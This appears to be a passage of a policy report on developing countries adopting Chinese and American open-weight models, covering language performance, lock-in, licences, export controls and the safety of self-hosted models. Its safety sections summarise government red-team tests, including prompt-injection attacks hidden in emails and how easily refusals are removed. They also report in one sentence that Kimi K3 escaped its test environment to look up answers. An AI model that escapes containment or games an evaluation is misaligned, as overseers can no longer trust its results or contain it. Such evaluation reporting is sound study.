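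Sunbird used one of them, Gemma 4 E2B, for a classroom assistant that runs offline on an Android phone. The compressed model takes up about 3.8 gigabytes. A child can ask a science question aloud in Luganda and get an answer in Luganda. Sunbird AI's *Sunbird Tutor · Gemma 4 E2B* rates the model as strongest in Luganda and usable for shorter answers in Acholi, and warns that its answers get worse in four other Ugandan languages. Sunbird also entered the assistant in a competition for projects built on Gemma 4, which would have been reason enough to choose Gemma.

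Sunbird also kept working with Qwen. In 2026 it released previews of two new models together, one built on Qwen 3.5 (about 9 billion parameters) and one on Gemma 4 E2B (about 5 billion), and tested both on the same translations. The scores below come from Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* and *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* and are averages of both translation directions.

| Language | Built on Qwen 3.5 (chrF) | Built on Gemma 4 (chrF) |
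|---|---|---|
| French, for comparison | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Swahili | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Luganda | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Yoruba | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Acholi | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Fulani | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Dinka | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The Qwen version did better in every African language except Nigerian Pidgin. Because it is almost twice the size, the comparison shows how much performance an adopter gives up by choosing the smaller model, which fits on a phone, rather than whether Qwen is the better base. The loss is small in Swahili and large in Acholi.

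Performance varies much more between languages than between the two models. Both translate Fulani badly, though it has tens of millions of speakers across West Africa. Sunbird AI rates the Qwen version's comprehension as good in 24 of its 67 African languages, moderate in 17 and basic in 26. These ratings roughly match how much training text the model had in each language. Sunbird AI recommends that a speaker check any output in the weakest languages, because people who don't know a language can't spot mistakes in fluent text.

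The gap with English is clearest in speech. When the Gemma version transcribed recordings, it got about 15% of English words wrong, 16% of Swahili words and 50% of Luganda words. The Luganda result is less bad than it looks, because Luganda puts into one long word what English spreads over several, and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. Measured by character, the error rate was 17% for Luganda and 8% for English.

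Crane AI Labs also chose its base model by size when it built a Swahili model for cheap phones. It picked the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for its balance of performance and memory use, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Google has an interest in promoting Gemma, but the choice matches Sunbird's.

### Southeast Asia's changing bases

AI Singapore has more text and more money than Sunbird, and it has built SEA-LION on several foreign base models. The third version included one model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and another on Google's Gemma 2. The fourth uses Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. AI Singapore continued pretraining Gemma 3 on about 500 billion tokens and Qwen 3 on about 100 billion, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). Even if every character in Sunflower's corpus counted as a token, the Gemma 3 corpus would be more than 600 times as large.

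The third version allows a comparison between base models that the same team trained further. *SEA-HELM* (2025), a benchmark for the region's languages, gives these scores out of 100 for models not yet trained as assistants.

| SEA-LION version 3, built on | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Thai | Tamil | Filipino | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.5 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 65.2 | 46.7 | 55.2 |
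| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 46.2 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.9 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 66.3 | 50.6 | 58.7 |

Gemma and Llama are both American, yet they differ by 10 points at nearly the same size. The gap is widest in Tamil, at 19 points. Tamil is also a major language of India and Sri Lanka, though a good score in Tamil is little evidence of how well a model handles Hindi or Bengali. The small Gemma version comes within 4 points of a Llama version almost eight times as large, so adopters can save a lot on hardware by choosing the right base model.

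Gemma leads Llama on the Southeast Asian tests partly because it was a better model of its size overall. *SEA-LION* (2025) reports that, after both were trained as assistants, the small version of Gemma scored 69.35 on the regional tests and the small version of Llama scored 61.84. Gemma also led on a set of English tests, by 35.43 to 30.39.

The choice of base model also affects which languages an adapted model covers. For version 4 of its SEA-LION models, AI Singapore included Khmer and Lao when it further trained Gemma, but not when it further trained Qwen. A Cambodian developer who prefers Qwen for its price or licence would have to repeat the Khmer training on that model.

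Supryadi and colleagues' Indonesian dilemmas showed that better scores in a language don't necessarily bring closer agreement with its speakers. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of regional text can evidently improve a model's Indonesian without much improving its judgement of what an Indonesian would do.

### Whether Chinese models do better

The claim that Chinese models serve poor countries' languages better relies heavily on the example of Sunflower. According to allAfrica, Sunbird also tried tools from Meta and Google and found that Qwen understood Ugandan languages better. 彼得斯 goes further and says Africa's future is being written in languages that Western companies have not yet learned to use.

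Sunbird's published results don't support this for the original models. Gemma 3 27B had a higher chrF score than Qwen 3 32B (0.227 against 0.192), while Qwen did better on BLEU, a measure based on whole words (2.85 against 1.79 out of 100). Qwen's word error rate was 141% and Gemma's was 373%. A rate above 100% usually means that a model kept generating text well past the end of the sentence, so Qwen probably added less extra text. Neither model could translate these languages usefully. On the exam, Gemma 2 got more answers right than Qwen 3 in all three languages, though it has less than a third as many parameters.

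Sunbird may have meant that Qwen learned the languages better during training, which is what matters to a developer. That could be true, but Akera and colleagues published no results for a Gemma or Llama model trained on the same text. Sunbird's two 2026 models differ in size, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

In Southeast Asia the evidence leans towards Gemma. *SEA-LION* reports that its small Gemma-based model beat Sailor 2 and the third version of SeaLLM, both built on Qwen, but these are its makers' own results, and the three teams used different training text. Alibaba's academy built an early SeaLLM on Meta's Llama 2 before switching to Qwen, Alibaba's own Chinese model.

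Among models that run on a server, Sunflower shows that Qwen is a good base for Ugandan languages, but not that it is the best. On a phone, Gemma has the advantage for users who need speech. Among large chat models that people use directly, DeepSeek was worse than GPT-4o at translating from Ugandan languages (0.308 against 0.354) and no better at translating into them. All of these models have newer versions, so their ranking may have changed.

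Adopters mostly cite cost as the advantage of Chinese models. allAfrica reports that Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses the Chinese model GLM to extract data and answer some customers, and Western models for complex or sensitive work. Some Kenyan users chose Chinese systems to digitise legal archives because the systems process large volumes of documents for a fraction of the price of American ones.

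Some developers avoid foreign base models. Vambo AI, a South African start-up, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model called MORENA from scratch for 12 African languages plus English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). Udinmwen's *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (2026) reports that MORENA beat larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a language benchmark. Local origin does not guarantee good performance, however. InkubaLM, an earlier African model with only 0.4 billion parameters, did no better than chance on the exam that Sunbird used.

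MORENA's 12 languages include Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, and all 12 are among the 24 that Sunbird's version of Qwen already understands well. A team in Africa that trains its own model also has to start with languages that have enough text, which Dinka and Fulani do not.

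## When adoption becomes dependency

A team that wants a model for Dinka or Fulani will probably start from a foreign base model for years to come, but that does not necessarily make the team dependent. As with telecom networks, users are dependent only if leaving is prohibitively difficult and the supplier has leverage over them.

A shop that sorts its email with Qwen doesn't depend on it if it could switch to Gemma in an afternoon. Alteredverse, the Singapore start-up, prefers Qwen because it likes the personality of the model's characters, but it doesn't depend on Qwen either, since it could put up with duller characters if Alibaba's terms got much worse.

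Reliance can also be mutual. American rules keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, so Chinese companies rent them in places such as Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a New York Times finding that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre. YTL, the parent of YTL AI Labs, owns the data centre. If Alibaba cut off Malaysian customers, it would risk losing computing power it needs, so it has less leverage than it appears to have.

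### A test for lock-in

An adopter is locked in when moving would cost more than it would gain from a better alternative. If C is the one-off cost of moving, g the yearly gain and T the number of years the adopter would use the alternative, it is locked in when

C > g × T

An imaginary company in Nairobi has an assistant that answers customers in Swahili. Switching to a rival model would save the company $40,000 a year, and it expects to keep the new model for two years, so it would save $80,000 before the cost of switching. The table gives illustrative switching costs, in thousands of dollars, from three starting points.

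| Cost of moving | From a closed model | From open weights on servers it controls | From open weights in a supplier's cloud bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Testing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Integration | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Temporary cover | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 110 | 70 | 140 |

Only the company that controls its own servers gains by moving. Keeping the new model for three years would bring a gain of $120,000, and the company with a closed model could then move too, but the company in the cloud bundle still could not.

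Open weights don't lower the costs in the first three rows of the table. The company has to convert its example conversations to the new model's format whichever model it is leaving. It also has to retrain, but this is cheap. Sunflower's continued pretraining took about 64 chip-hours, which would cost about $460 at the $7.19 an hour that The Business Times gives for a newer Nvidia chip in November. The $5,000 in the table would pay for ten such runs. Testing costs far more, because people who know Swahili well have to read and compare hundreds of answers.

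The savings come in the last two rows. Many open-weight models run on the same software, so the company can swap one for another without rebuilding the connections to its customer records. The old model also keeps working until the new one is ready, whereas a company that loses a closed model at short notice has to pay for a stopgap. Much of this advantage disappears in a cloud bundle, because the company can take the weights but also has to move the records, logins and monitoring it set up with the cloud supplier's tools.

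The cost of moving also limits the supplier's leverage. If the rival model is no better than the old one, the cloud supplier could raise its charges by almost $70,000 a year and the company would still lose money over two years by leaving. Alibaba can't do this to a company that runs Qwen on its own machines, because it doesn't charge that company. A company can therefore be locked in to a model without depending on the model's developer.

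An adopter that does a lot of its own training has more to repeat if it switches to another base model. According to Digital Applied (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind one of its models went into the base, a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor would have to redo expensive training to change the base, but it also has less reason to fear Moonshot because it did most of the training itself.

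### What each supplier could withdraw

Meinhardt and colleagues argue that the more of its AI stack a country gets from abroad, the more dependent it becomes. What a supplier or government could take away differs by layer.

| Layer | Who could withdraw it | What the adopter would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Nobody, in practice | The working model |
| Chips | The manufacturer, or a government that controls exports | Chips already installed |
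| Cloud service | The cloud company, or a government that sanctions it or its customers | Weights and data stored elsewhere |
| Software tools | The company that maintains them | Installed versions, without updates |
| Trained staff | Nobody | Their skills, some of which fit only one supplier's products |
| Next release | The developer, or its government | The current model |

Nvidia's CUDA, the software most AI developers use to run work on its chips, is the standard example of a tool that keeps customers with one manufacturer. Sharma sees China trying to build something similar around its models. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unusual number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out this spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. If developers get used to models that run best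 on Chinese chips, they have a reason to buy those chips. But Sharma concedes that no model has yet become a standard the way CUDA has, and for now the strongest tie between software and hardware is American.

### Malaysia's Huawei chips

Different countries can control different layers of an AI system, as happened in Malaysia in May 2025. Deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced a "sovereign" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI servers by 2026. The system she launched had only eight Ascend chips and a copy of DeepSeek, run by a local company, Skyvast, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. In w.media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*, Teo argued that the system was sovereign because Malaysians would manage the data on servers in Malaysia.

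David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here". Taipei Times (2025) reports that Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei on Tuesday without giving a reason. By Wednesday the trade ministry was calling the project a private initiative of Skyvast and Huawei and promising to respect all applicable export-control laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, which seems inconsistent with the eight Teo mentioned in her speech, unless Skyvast got them from someone else.

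Sharma writes that Malaysia backed down amid American pressure, and the timing supports her. The week before, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" might break American export controls, because their design and production allegedly relied on American technology. The department later dropped the phrase, as Lim (2025) explains in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*. American officials were also pressing Malaysia to stop companies from smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia wanted to host data centres full of Nvidia chips, so it had a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

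The leverage in this case was American and applied to the chips, not the model, though writers often cite the case as a warning about dependence on China. Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei but not those about DeepSeek. Malaysia could have run the same weights on Nvidia chips, but it would then have relied on the United States for the hardware. "Sovereign" in Teo's sense covers who holds the data and who runs the machines, and neither protected the project.

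### Cloud regions, courses and state money

Meinhardt and colleagues report that Huawei sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries. Customers who adopt it this way belong in the last column of the switching-cost table, as do users of the Arabic model that came with Huawei's Egyptian cloud region (a group of data centres). A customer that can use a model only through Huawei's cloud is in much the same position as a customer of OpenAI, whereas one that can download the model and run it elsewhere loses mainly what it spent on integration if it leaves.

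The Chinese cloud companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent told The Wire China that they have 37 availability zones, or separate clusters of data centres, in Southeast Asia, against 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Not all of the Chinese zones can run AI. Chinese clouds can also save customers money. Alteredverse estimates that Alibaba's servers cut its costs by 70 to 80%. Alteredverse tests Qwen on its own machines and may move the finished product to Alibaba's cloud.

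Huawei's training pledges in Africa and Pakistan may matter less than their size suggests. Some of the skills such courses teach, like preparing data and testing answers, apply to any model, though knowing how to run Huawei's chips is less transferable. Alibaba has also offered an Indonesian researcher free training in Qwen and free tokens, and American companies run similar courses. The Chinese and American companies' headline figures count students and don't show how many later chose that company's products at work.

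Demand has been weak in at least one large country, Indonesia. A representative of a big Chinese technology group told The Wire China that his company's AI efforts there were about as useful as "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot". Paratekno, which sells Huawei's cloud in Indonesia, has signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten have shown any interest in AI models.

State money is more convincing evidence that something like the telecom buildout could happen again. The government of Guangxi, a Chinese province that borders Vietnam, invested 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in an AI centre in Kuala Lumpur with Zetrix, the company behind the NurAI assistant. That is close to what ZTE lent Ethiopia in 2006, though Guangxi's money is an investment in a joint venture rather than a loan. Meanwhile, Malaysia's digital ministry is giving government workers more Google AI products.

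### Licences that charge the host

Adopters that can't afford a server for a very large model usually rent access from a company that hosts it. With an unrestricted licence, many hosts can offer the same model and compete on price, so no single host has much leverage. Moonshot's July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 interferes with this competition. If a company that sells access to models takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the licence for the previous generation, K2, only required very large services to display the model's name.

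The threshold is low enough to cover almost every cloud company, according to the technology blog Interconnected. It applies to total revenue, so a national phone company that offered K3 to local businesses would probably exceed it with its phone revenue alone. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff needs no agreement. When the weights came out, seven hosts were already selling access, most at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Competition had therefore not yet lowered the price, perhaps because Moonshot takes a share.

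Llama has a commercial clause too, but it affects far fewer companies. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires companies to get a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released, and the *Llama 3.2 Community License* sets the same threshold. The clause restricts a handful of giant rivals and doesn't affect a company hosting the model in Lagos or São Paulo.

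Sharma argues that the important difference is where the money goes, since Meta's free models support a private advertising business, while China's support state-backed chips and data centres. This argument fits Alibaba, which owns a cloud business, better than Moonshot, which has too little computing power to serve everyone and so needs other hosts. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new customers after K3's launch.

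The clause also gives Washington more influence over people who use K3 abroad. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American law may treat a simple download as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected notes that a contract with Moonshot is much easier to restrict. The Trump administration is reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. Under sanctions, a Kenyan company that rented K3 from an American cloud could lose it overnight, even though neither Kenya nor China had done anything, while a company running its own copy on its own server could keep using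 it.

### Waiting for the next release

Downloaded weights keep working, but newer models surpass them. A farmers' cooperative may be happy with a three-year-old model that answers questions about its crops well, but a software company whose competitors use newer models can't wait that long to upgrade. The next release matters most in Sharma's argument, and in 2026 it became less certain because of commercial decisions by Chinese developers, Chinese export controls, and American limits on chips.

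Alibaba has changed course twice this year. In June The Wire China reported that the latest Qwen models were available only by subscription. In August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such release for its top "Max" line, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. In November it withheld the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max, but promised to make smaller versions available soon, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

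Anyone who wants the best Qwen model must now send requests to Alibaba. The low price makes this tempting. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) puts it at $4.50 per million output tokens, less than a third of Kimi K3's price. Still, most adopters have lost little so far. Few could have run Qwen4-Max themselves, because its 2.4 trillion parameters would take up about 1,200 gigabytes even at half a byte each. It also came first on only four of the sixteen tests that Alibaba published. It would be much more serious if Alibaba withheld the small models, which people in Kampala and Jakarta retrain.

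The Chinese government could also restrict releases. In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai, where China committed itself to open-source models and offered AI as an "international public good", according to Lim and Wen. That same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

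The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it does not affect the Qwen and DeepSeek weights that people have already downloaded. Future open releases that contain restricted technology would go through a simplified licensing process. This is lenient, but the government can still refuse a licence. The outright bans are narrower. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists among them large models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve national defence, which few adopters abroad would expect to get anyway.

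The draft also leaves access through websites, apps and paid interfaces unrestricted, but puts conditions on running restricted models on servers abroad. This makes sense for Beijing, since a service keeps the technology in China. But it works against adopters, because a supplier can cut off a service, while nobody can take back a model that is already running on servers abroad.

So far, the registration requirement appears mild. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October and that, according to an account linked to Chinese state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. If that is right, the procedure took two well-known companies less than a week. It is not yet clear how officials would treat a model clearly ahead of its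 American rivals.

American policy also affects Chinese releases. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for data centres outside China that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One of the people blamed the delay partly on measures by OpenAI and Anthropic that make their models harder to distil, and said the chip rule could push the release to 2027.

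A longer wait between releases would hurt adopters less than it might seem. If a developer released a model every year instead of every six months, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six, so adopters would on average be three months further behind. Z.ai has also found a partial substitute for training larger models. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model of 750 billion parameters and says it performs like models three or four times as large. The bigger risk is that a national measure affects every developer in the country at once. An adopter that divides its work between Qwen and Kimi, which are both Chinese, has some protection if Alibaba changes its release policy, but none if the Chinese or US government restricts Chinese models. Dividing the work between Qwen and Gemma, which is American, protects against both.

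### Whether adopters can leave

Adopters in Southeast Asia already mix suppliers from both countries. Alvin Yap, who runs Alteredverse, estimates that half of Singapore's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models, while the other half use only Western ones. YTL trained its own Ilmu models on Nvidia chips and draws on Chinese developers' published research. Sunbird works with both Qwen and Gemma.

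Most of these examples involve choosing a model for a new project, which is easier than replacing one that thousands of people use every day. AI Singapore comes closer to that kind of replacement, since it switched from Llama to Qwen between two versions of SEA-LION. Its switch shows that an adopter can leave an American supplier for a Chinese one after a large investment in retraining. But AI Singapore has the backing of a rich government, and a ministry in a poorer country might not manage it.

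The argument that dependency is growing relies more on recent trends than on present facts. Meinhardt and colleagues observed in December 2025 that Chinese licences were becoming more permissive. Seven months later Moonshot adopted more restrictive terms, and MiniMax has also written a licence that gives it a share of the proceeds from particularly profitable uses. Bundles of models, chips and cloud services would make it harder to leave a supplier just as free alternatives became scarcer. But nobody has yet documented a Chinese AI supplier using an adopter's dependency to extract a concession.

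The known interruptions came from the American side. The ban that briefly cut off overseas access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 affected a closed American model, and American pressure preceded Malaysia's retraction. Most adopters already depend on American chips and clouds. Chinese weights reduce their reliance on American models, but not on those chips and clouds.

Better data could show whether adoption is becoming dependency. Hugging Face records the base model of many derivative models, so researchers could follow organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America from one release to the next and count how often they switch model families. The same records would show if Southeast Asian teams stopped mixing base models, which Sharma considers a warning sign. They would not cover private systems. To study those, researchers would need government contracts that specify where the model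 runs, who owns the retrained weights and what the ministry must pay to leave.

The most useful evidence would be the bills from adopters that have moved a working service. If a move typically takes a few weeks' work, as the price of retraining suggests, open weights have done much of what their supporters hoped. If most of the money goes on getting records out of someone else's cloud, a government that wants to stay independent should spend less time on which country the model comes from and more on the hosting contract.

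## How safety standards travel with models

Where an adopter runs a model affects safety as well as cost, because many protections are part of the developer's service. When Z.ai runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it can block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. A university in Dakar that downloads the weights gets only the safeguards that Z.ai trained into the model.

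A country's safety choices can reach other countries through the model itself. They can also spread through law, when a parliament copies foreign rules or a government decides which models its companies may release abroad. Governments can also agree on common standards and tests in international institutions. These routes can lead to different results. For example, a country can run a Chinese model under a law based on Europe's.

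### Dangerous help and political speech

Safety norms limit help with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and other harms that nearly every government wants to prevent, while political content norms protect a government's authority or its version of events. An official in Nairobi might accept a Chinese developer's rule against helping with chemical weapons but reject its position on Taiwan.

Official rules often combine safety and security. China's tests for public chatbots treat political subversion as a safety problem, and Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. In Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. China also wants AI to remain under human control, which in practice means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

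Some American proposals also combine security with ideology. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes a standard for trustworthy models. It would measure both how easily attackers can hijack a model and the model's "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A country that adopted this standard would also adopt the US government's list of adversaries.

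The two kinds of norm may also interact inside a model. In research by the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Just Security, DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. The cause is uncertain and R1 is an old model, but the finding suggests that testing political answers and safety separately can miss such interactions.

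### Safeguards in the weights and in the service

The table shows what happens to common safeguards when an adopter runs its own copy of a model.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What the adopter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in post-training | Weights | The refusals, which are fairly easy to remove |
| Skills the model lacks because the developer filtered its training data | Weights | The gap, which is harder to undo |
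| Filters that check requests and answers | Developer's service | Nothing, unless it adds its own |
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer's service | Nothing, unless it adds its own |
| Later fixes | Developer's service or next release | Nothing, until it downloads a new version |

Companies that rent out other developers' models don't necessarily test them for safety. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, and leaves safety testing to the customer. A small company in Lagos that rents such a model may have no filter unless it builds one.

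A downloaded model can also behave in ways that nobody chose. In August, Kimi K3 escaped the closed environment it was being tested in and searched online for the test's answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra filters, as a self-hosting adopter would. It found that the model's caution depended on how people phrased their requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose, and publicly known tricks for getting round refusals made little difference. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks with no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more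 often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a worse result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The two sets of results are probably compatible, at least on hacking, if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's ten exercises than CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests. Refusing every such task also hinders people who defend networks, because they need to know whether a flaw is exploitable.

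CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the American models under different conditions. It tested Claude and GPT-5.5 as the public uses them, with their developers' service filters on, but tested GLM-5.2's weights alone. The comparison helps someone choosing between using Claude as a hosted service and running GLM-5.2, but it doesn't show whether Chinese developers train less caution into their weights than American developers do. To test that, CAISI would have to run an American open-weight model, such as Gemma or gpt-oss, in the same way as GLM-5.2.

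Refusals protect other people from the user, but an adopter also needs protection from outsiders. An attacker might hide instructions in an email for an AI office assistant to follow. None of 31 publicly available attacks of this type succeeded against GLM-5.2, and CAISI thinks it is probably more robust than other open-weight models. But when CAISI developed attacks specifically for each model, the closed American models resisted them for longer than GLM-5.2 did.

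All these results are for the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI (2026) warns that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist prompts designed to bypass them. The warning applies equally to Llama and Gemma, which are also open-weight. CAISI did not test copies modified to stop refusing requests, so its figures are a lower bound on the misuse to expect.

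In one test of Kimi K3, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers switched off the American models' service filters for these measurements so that the results would compare skill rather than caution. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and a real one would be harder to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

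They published the assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. Neither government could make Moonshot wait or add safeguards.

Weak safeguards matter more as open models become more capable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous capability that developers restrict with filters in a closed model may therefore be available within a year in an open model without filters.

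### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot made a safety choice that stays with the weights. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the text and practice exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the general coding material. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

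Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes their effect visible. Constantin reports the following scores on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over K3. This small reduction moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to just below it, which matches Moonshot's stated aim. Anyone who wants more help with hacking can still download DeepSeek's model.

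The effect may have been modest partly because the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model presumably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining.

Everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro or builds on it inherits this choice. The model lacks the skill instead of refusing to use it, so an adopter who wanted it back would have to find suitable material and train the model on it. Some adopters might have good reason to. Moonshot itself argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A bank's security team in Accra loses some of that help, as criminals do, because Moonshot, in Beijing, judged the risk to be greater than the benefit.

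China proposed export controls a week before the release, including a ban on exporting AI that generates malware. The proposal can hardly be the whole explanation, since Moonshot must have removed the material before it trained the model. But Moonshot may have known the proposal was coming.

### Caution in less-resourced languages

A model that never learned a skill lacks it in every language, but its refusals are less dependable in Swahili or Telugu, because few of the post-training examples that teach refusal are in those languages.

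In 2025, government testers from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and several other places tried two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, non-violent crime and privacy. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the language model that graded the answers. A team that can't afford human graders may therefore get misleading results in the languages it cares about.

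UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark, similarly found that English benchmarks overestimate safety in African languages. It builds on questions that 155 experts wrote for African settings, in fields such as health care. In tests of thirteen models, about half of them designed to screen other models' answers, caution learned in English carried over only partly to these languages.

Retraining a model that barely understands a local language, such as Acholi, makes it more useful to people who speak that language, including those planning crimes. Its refusals may not improve at the same rate, especially if the new training examples are all translations and ordinary conversations. CAISI did not break its GLM-5.2 results down by language, so they can't replace an adopter's own tests after retraining.

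### Tiered rules for open models in China

Chinese law could determine which models adopters can download. Chinese legal scholars have proposed what they call tiered governance. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a version that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court.

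- Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only have to file it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not release core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers would be barred from releasing. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the tiers to the public.

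None of this is law yet, although the export controls proposed in October would partly implement the middle tier. Huang's list consists of safety norms that a government in Africa or Latin America might well share, but Chen's top tier concerns China's national security. Officials could use that tier to withhold a model because it was dangerous or merely because it was too good to give to competitors, and adopters abroad would have no way to tell which reason applied.

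China may regulate open-weight releases lightly. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the most advanced models changes little for China's security, because few people can run them at a threatening scale and the United States, which can, already has better models. This argument is weaker for other countries' security, because a criminal group doesn't need a national data centre and can rent access to a model it can't run itself.

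### What adopting countries require

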